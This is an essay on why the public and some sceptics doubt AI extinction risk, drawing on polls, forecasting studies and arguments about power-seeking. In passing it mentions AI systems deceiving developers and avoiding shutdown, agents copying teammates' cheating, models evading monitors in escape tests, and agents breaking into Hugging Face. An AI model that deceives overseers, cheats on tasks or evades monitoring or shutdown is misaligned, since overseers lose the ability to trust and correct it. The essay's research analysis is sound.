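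Most of these polls came soon after Hubinger's warning and the other alarms of September 2026, so some of the worry may fade, but much of it is older. The pollster YouGov surveyed 20,810 Americans in 2023 and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) measured 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The Argument's poll also predates the September warnings.

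### Doubt about companies, and about machines that act alone

Many people fear the owners and users of AI more than AI itself. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order, although most Americans in that poll worried about both.

The polls come closest to showing doubt about AI's power when people say they fear misuse more than loss of control. These people may think of AI as a tool that is dangerous in the wrong hands but has no aims of its own, or they may think AI is extremely capable and have a low opinion of people. Both worries count as concern about AI risk, but they lead to different policies, since a law against misuse does little about a system that escapes its operators.

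In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 73% worried the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. By 55% to 13%, its respondents thought slowing AI development would be good.

Distrust can increase worry, because there is more to fear from a dangerous technology if careless people control it. It can also reduce worry, because someone who distrusts executives may not believe them when they say their products could kill everyone. In the Politico poll, 26% thought such warnings were marketing, meant to make AI look more powerful or important, while about half thought the executives believed what they said. The 26% may well include people who expect less of AI than its makers do, but they have a reason to, since the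 people making the claims stand to profit from them.

### Worried, but about other things first

Far more people fear AI than treat it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Most of those who named AI must therefore have had something else in mind, such as jobs.

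Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. The ABC poll fits this explanation. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

The gap is even wider when people can name any problem. In September 2026, 1% of Americans told Gallup that the advancement of computers or technology was the country's most important problem, while 30% named the government or poor leadership (Gallup's *Most Important Problem*). The same share, 1%, named the environment or climate change. Millions of Americans worry about climate change, so a low ranking on this list is poor evidence that people doubt a danger or underestimate its cause.

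People also rank AI below other possible causes of extinction. In YouGov's August survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three causes they thought most likely to end humanity.

| Cause | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |

Forecasters rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and the public does not. The two groups differ at least as much in how they judge the other threats as in how they judge AI. Hardly any specialist thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to cause extinction this century, but the public may rate asteroids higher because everyone knows one wiped out the dinosaurs. The survey is more than a year old, and opinion may have shifted since.

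AI ranked low as early as 2018, when GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, asked Americans to rate 15 global risks. Respondents gave harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology the lowest average likelihood, 45%, and rated only climate change lower than AI for impact (GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*).

### What the public expects of AI

LEAP, the forecasting panel, gives the best comparison between the public and specialists because both groups answer the same questions. In April and May 2026, it asked them to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change the world. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as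 agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

Panelists divided 100% of probability among the levels, and the researchers calculated each person's average level. Someone who split the probability evenly between levels 7 and 8 would score 7.5. The table gives the mean scores and the three groups' answers to other LEAP questions from spring 2026, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

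| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level on the scale for 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks, 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

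The public expects AI to matter somewhat more than credit cards, while the experts expect it to matter about as much as electricity. The gap had widened over the previous nine months, as the public's mean rose by 0.07 and the experts' by 0.20. So the public seems to have revised its views less while AI was advancing very quickly.

Earlier LEAP surveys also found that the public expected less progress than experts did. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 75% for the median expert, and expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by then, compared with 18%. The experts' mathematics forecasts have already proved too low, so the public's were further off. To check whether careless answers could explain the difference, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public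 who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress.

The public expects less of AI than experts do, but it does not dismiss the possibility of transformative AI. In the first LEAP survey, the public gave AI a 22% chance of matching the Industrial Revolution or the printing press by 2040, compared with the experts' 32%. However, most of LEAP's public participants often take part in research, so they may pay more attention to such questions than most people do.

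Most people also don't think there is a limit that AI can't pass. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an autumn 2025 poll in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 63% thought that people would become unable to control it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that 82.6% of respondents in Sweden expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. The public's doubts seem to be mainly about how soon AI will reach a given level.

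Even that may be fairly new. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a 2018 survey, Americans gave earlier dates than AI researchers did for machines that outperform people at most economically useful tasks. The comparison is rough because LEAP uses different definitions, but it seems likely that researchers have since shortened their forecasts a great deal while the public has not.

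People know less about what current systems can do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, just under half of American adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer still could judge its ability to act to avoid being shut down. These are among the abilities that matter most for loss of control. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system can deceive its developers is missing one of the main reasons to think testing might fail.

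### Why people might expect too little

People are bad at predicting exponential growth. In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to estimate later values. In some tests, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

People could make this mistake about AI's progress on long tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete 25-minute software tasks 80% of the time, and by April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about 90 minutes at the same success rate. Someone who expected task length to keep growing by 65 minutes every eight months would predict eight-hour tasks in about April 2030, while someone who expected it to keep multiplying by 3.6 would predict them in about March 2027.

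The experts' median of 2030 is what linear extrapolation would produce, though they may have reached it another way. The public's median of 2037 is seven years later than even linear extrapolation implies. The same group expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, so its two medians suggest that AI would then need about ten years to gain another five hours. People who answered this way either expected progress to slow sharply or did not connect the two questions, so failing to anticipate accelerating progress does not fully explain their answers.

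People may also underestimate AI because they judge it by the products they have used. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, and that 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Many who do use AI have used only the free or older versions. Someone whose chatbot made up a restaurant last year will find it hard to believe that a related system can prove theorems.

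The public may doubt the risk because it underestimates AI, but experience with AI doesn't reliably make people more afraid. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among all Americans. Fear can also lead people to use AI less. In the British poll reported by LBC, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. So some people may know little about the newest systems because they already worry about AI and avoid them.

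Finally, people may dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, as Price suggested of researchers in 2013. YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction allows a crude test, since 16% of people picked AI, compared with 3% for a zombie apocalypse and 2% for an alien invasion. Most people who chose AI were therefore not treating it as a joke, though the result doesn't show why the others left it out. Science fiction might even make people more worried. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge events to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, and many people have seen films in which machines attack the humans who made them.

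### Does learning about AI make people more worried?

Survey evidence is mixed. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but the share was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored highly on knowledge of AI were more likely to consider its risks a good reason not to develop very advanced systems. But experience of working in technology seems to make little difference. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of everyone.

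Age may also partly explain the 49%. In August 2025, 34% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those 65 or over. The younger group was about twice as likely to name AI as a probable cause of extinction. Young people might have other reasons to worry, such as longer careers ahead of them, and might also be more willing to call themselves knowledgeable.

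Public fear of AI hasn't clearly grown with its power either. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI had improved enormously since 2023. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising to 39%.

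Other measures did rise. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. By September, after the warnings about extinction, the figure was 53%. Perhaps many people never noticed how much AI had improved, or perhaps their objections to AI in daily life have little to do with its most advanced abilities.

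An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing what people believe about AI and then measuring their concern. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read forecasts of job losses from transformative AI, predicted for 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, 2025).

Hearing forecasts of shorter timelines made people slightly more worried about automation but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). ScienceBlog adds that most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose only one person in five believed the forecast, and worry rose by 10 points among those who did. Average worry would rise by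 only 2 points, even though belief had a large effect. The experiment shows that a short message about timelines changes little, but not what would happen if people were convinced. It also concerned jobs rather than existential risk, and it ran in March 2024, when a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd.

A longer and more personal argument had a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 and raised objections, and the audience then asked questions. Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who completed both surveys,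 the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

This is weak evidence that underestimating AI had caused anyone's doubt. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The talk also covered the danger as a whole, including why AI might be hard to control, so nobody can tell whether new beliefs about AI's abilities caused the change. Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who knew a lot. If ignorance were the main source of doubt, the newcomers should have given lower estimates,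 though newcomers willing to spend an evening on the subject are not typical.

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction have the same problem, since they described the danger itself. A better test would be to show people what current systems can do, without warning them of any danger, check that their expectations had changed, and only then ask about the risk. Joris Lammers and colleagues did something similar with the coronavirus in March 2020. They found that Americans underestimated how fast cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased support for social distancing. That result may not carry over to AI, because faster growth of a virus plainly means more illness, while more capable AI could mean more danger, better medicine or both.

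### Less impressed but more pessimistic

In LEAP, the public expected the least of AI but was also the least optimistic about its effect on the United States, which suggests that low expectations don't make people complacent. Only 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 72.7% of experts, but the two groups were about equally likely to expect AI to harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

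One explanation is that people who underestimate AI underestimate its benefits too. They have little reason to welcome AI if they doubt that it will cure diseases or make work easier, but can already see fake videos and fewer jobs for graduates. In the ABC poll, only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs. Showing such people what AI can do might make them more hopeful about it overall, but also more worried about extinction.

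The strongest evidence for the original charge comes from the LEAP question about a serious accident or attack. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's estimate was 35%, about half the estimates of the experts and superforecasters. Here the public expects less of AI and also gives lower odds of harm, as we would expect if the charge were true. This is consistent with the polls in which most people are concerned, because a person can be very concerned about something that probably won't happen, such as a bad biopsy result.

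But comparing three groups can't show that one belief causes the other. Experts differ from the public in education, income and familiarity with the companies, any of which could affect their answers. A better test would be whether the members of the public who expect least of AI also give the lowest odds of harm. The superforecasters' answers are a reason not to assume that they do. Superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour tasks soonest and gave the highest odds of a serious event, yet they were also the most optimistic about AI's overall effect, and in 2022 superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than experts did.

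Most people do not doubt that AI could be dangerous, so the claim that the public doubts the risk because it underestimates AI is mostly wrong. It may still be true of some of the quarter or so who are unconcerned, and the public does seem to underestimate how fast AI will advance. Correcting that could make people see the risk as more urgent, because someone who doesn't expect AI to be able to do a day's programming until 2037 has little reason to demand a law this year.

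Whether the public underestimates AI might matter less for how high a priority voters give it. Almost all the voters who already think AI is likely to cause human extinction put other issues first, so persuading more people that AI is powerful would not necessarily make them rank it higher. Disbelief in the risk is also not the main obstacle to regulation. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, a larger share than were worried about human survival.

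## Do well-informed sceptics doubt the risk for the same reason?

Someone can expect AI to become extremely capable and still think it very unlikely to destroy humanity. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who had studied the subject and disagreed about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. These sceptics therefore did not doubt the risk because they thought machines would never match people. The XPT had earlier found a smaller gap, with AI experts giving a probability of extinction about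 eight times as high as superforecasters did.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. In April and May 2023 the two groups read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise that opponent's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

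Opinions changed little. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.1% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk, not to anything a sceptic had said. First estimates also varied widely within each group, from one in a billion to 3% among the sceptics and from 4% to 65% among the concerned participants.

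The disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement. Academics who try adversarial collaboration rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

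The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it left out a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's outlook but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. A wider definition might therefore have changed the estimates a good deal. It would probably not have closed the gap, because the groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

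### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. The table gives median answers for seven, all about events by 2030 except the last. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

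| Event | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: AI risk if it does / does not | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: AI risk if it does / does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
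| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
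| World output grows by more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% | 26% / 20% | 2% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

Each group would pay most attention to people like themselves. If the safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harm. Evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise their estimate tenfold, while a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI would not affect it.

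The METR question did most to bring opponents together, but it narrowed a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about one. This small change mostly reflects how probabilities work rather than stubbornness. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Yael put the risk at 22.9% and the chance of the METR finding at 31.5%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% with the finding and fall to 19.4% without it. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, those two figures average to the original 22.9%. Anyone whose estimates are consistent will get the same result, because a person who expects to become less worried should already be less worried. The gap narrows on average only because Yael's opponent thought the finding less likely than Yael did. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher.

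Several of these questions look different in late 2026. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result seem to settle the one about mathematics. The sceptics had thought such success twice as likely as the concerned group had, and neither group expected it to matter much. So the sceptics did not always underestimate AI more than the concerned group did, and people may learn little about the danger, as they understand it, from even a spectacular advance.

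The METR question is still open, but parts of the scenario it describes have become more plausible. AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and recent models are better at evading a monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's escape tests. Neither case shows an AI system copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown in the outside world. Still, a sceptic who gave the full finding a 1% chance in 2023 has good reason to give it a higher chance now.

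The five safety researchers include Christiano and Nate Soares, who are both still alarmed. If neither halves his risk estimate by 2030, the other three would all have to halve theirs for the answer to be yes. The concerned group say they would be more alarmed if the answer were no.

### Slower, but not safe

The sceptics still saw substantial risk over a longer period. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%.

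Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of such an outcome before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. But the wider definition also narrows the gap between the groups considerably. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', while its estimate for the wider set of outcomes by that date was less than five times theirs. Many sceptics thought AI could do terrible harm this century without killing everyone.

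The sceptics expected AI to gain influence much more slowly than the concerned participants did. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three sceptics said this would never happen. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned participants.

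The charge of underestimation therefore has some force on speed. The two groups' forecasts for explosive economic growth did not overlap. The highest sceptic gave 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant gave 15%. Yet if such growth did occur, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk only to 0.5%, compared with the concerned group's 26%. Even after conceding the point about speed, the sceptics would put the risk about fifty times lower. Across both groups, ten people thought explosive growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

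The groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five events, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five successes, each with a 95% chance given the ones before, the risk is about 23%. Both lists can sound sensible, and the results are close to the two groups' first estimates. Neither method depends on how clever AI becomes, so better forecasts of its abilities would not show which list is right.

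### Would a powerful AI seek power over people?

The groups disagreed most about what AI would do of its own accord. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates factual premises from definitional, causal and moral ones. This disagreement is mainly causal, since it concerns what would make a capable system turn against people, whereas underestimating AI would be a factual mistake.

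The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the leading arguments that some systems would. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets it out as six claims about the world by 2070.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, which pursue what people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
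4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Someone could be certain of the first two claims, give each of the other four a 20% chance if the earlier ones hold, and arrive at a total risk of 0.16%. That is almost the same as the median sceptic's estimate, even though this person would have a very high opinion of AI.

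Thorstad concentrates on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue certain things, such as power, because they help with almost any goal. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might also seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity for good, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

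People usually bridge this gap by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that some will, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and harmless. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. The standard examples involve very simple systems, such as a program that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well to make this kind of mistake. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

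Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the idea of power-seeking with a mathematical proof in 2021. Roughly, they showed that for most possible sets of values, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If we randomly assign a different value to each of the four outcomes, switching off will be best only a quarter of the time. With a million states in the room, switching off would almost never be best.

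Thorstad replies that nobody assigns an agent's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go in. If a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

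The best reply to Thorstad is that an AI can know what people want without acting on it. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan in conversation, which is weak evidence about how an AI agent behaves when working towards a reward. The agents that copied their teammates' cheating in Sumer Vaid's experiments ran on leading models that could very probably explain why cheating is wrong. Carlsmith's fourth claim also requires only that *some* systems seek power, so it could be true even if most never do.

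This reply makes serious misalignment more believable, but cheating on a task is very different from trying to disempower humanity. A few power-seeking systems would also face opposition from people and perhaps from other AI systems. One concerned participant, asked for the best sceptical arguments, suggested that a community of AI systems with different interests might uphold the existing order. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove catastrophic power-seeking. If he is right, nobody should treat an AI takeover as the expected result of building powerful AI. But the failure of those arguments does not justify an estimate as low as 0.1%. An estimate that low needs positive reasons to think AI systems will leave people in charge.

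### Human frailty and safer designs

Other critics think the real danger lies in people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity only if people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious in how they design, use or regulate it. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are good reasons to do that anyway. These critics conclude that there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

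This argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of AI, though some people who make it think AI is overrated, and one critic quoted in the paper blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". The argument can even make the danger seem closer, because a reckless government could cause a disaster with systems far short of superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that addressing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they object mainly to the conclusion about spending. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover could happen. Separate research groups might also each act reasonably, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender could call that a collective human failing, but then every technological accident would count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. Human failings may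 also be too hard to fix in time.

A more optimistic view is that engineers will find safe designs. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into AI systems and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks today's language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, which may explain part of his confidence, but his argument about design would apply equally to a very powerful system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has likewise said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

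The psychologist Steven Pinker says more bluntly that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Others have argued that people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off, or that AI would protect humans because it depends on them for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues find both arguments unconvincing, because a superintelligence could manipulate people and acquire resources in other ways. Decisions made before anyone builds such a system are a more promising safeguard. People who worry about AI agree, but they fear that competition will lead companies and governments to make those decisions badly.

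The jet engine comparison has a similar weakness. Engineers learned from crashes because the rest of the world survived them. They could learn from the failures of weaker AI systems in the same way, if stronger systems fail for similar reasons. Whether stronger systems will do so is uncertain, but that is a question about engineering and institutions, and a person can be optimistic about it without underestimating AI.

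### Explaining a belief by a bias

If some sceptics do doubt the risk because they underestimate AI, that explains their belief but doesn't show that it is false. Similarly, if a colleague predicts rain every morning whatever the weather, her forecast is not evidence for or against rain. Discovering a bias is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but the question still has to be settled by looking at the arguments and evidence.

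Concern about AI risk may also have explanations other than the strength of the arguments. People who find the arguments alarming are more likely to work on AI risk, so the field will seem more worried than the wider group of people who have considered them. Imagine 1,000 people whose estimates average 5%. If only those above 20% join the field, a survey of the field will find an average above 20%, whatever the true risk is. Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Swoboda and colleagues quote critics who say that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and attracts investment, but they find no evidence that such talk caused the recent boom. They think ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the worry. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, so a commercial motive could just as well produce false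 reassurance.

Sceptical superforecasters may have learned to expect too little change over a century, because they earned their reputation on questions that typically closed within months, and the world rarely changes completely in that time. The organisers of the 2023 study also chose the sceptics for their low estimates. The organisers noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Such differences in temperament could influence either side without showing which is right.

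Lasting disagreement does not prove that anyone is biased. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must agree if they have common knowledge of each other's rationality and conclusions. But real people rarely start with the same probabilities. In the 2023 study, sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

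In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress more than experts did, and they also gave a lower probability of extinction from AI. If they thought the risk was low partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise their estimates.

In the follow-up to the XPT, superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the 2023 sceptics' estimate rose fivefold when they assumed explosive growth. A fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' original 0.38% to almost 2%, which is not far below the XPT experts' 3% but a tenth of the concerned group's 20%. But people may misjudge how their estimates would change. Several concerned participants had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, then lowered them when governments began to take an interest.

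The comparison between superforecasters and experts also involves only two groups, which differ in many other ways. Individual XPT participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, but this doesn't fully test the charge of underestimation, because the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. A more relevant test is due in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants forecast whether Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
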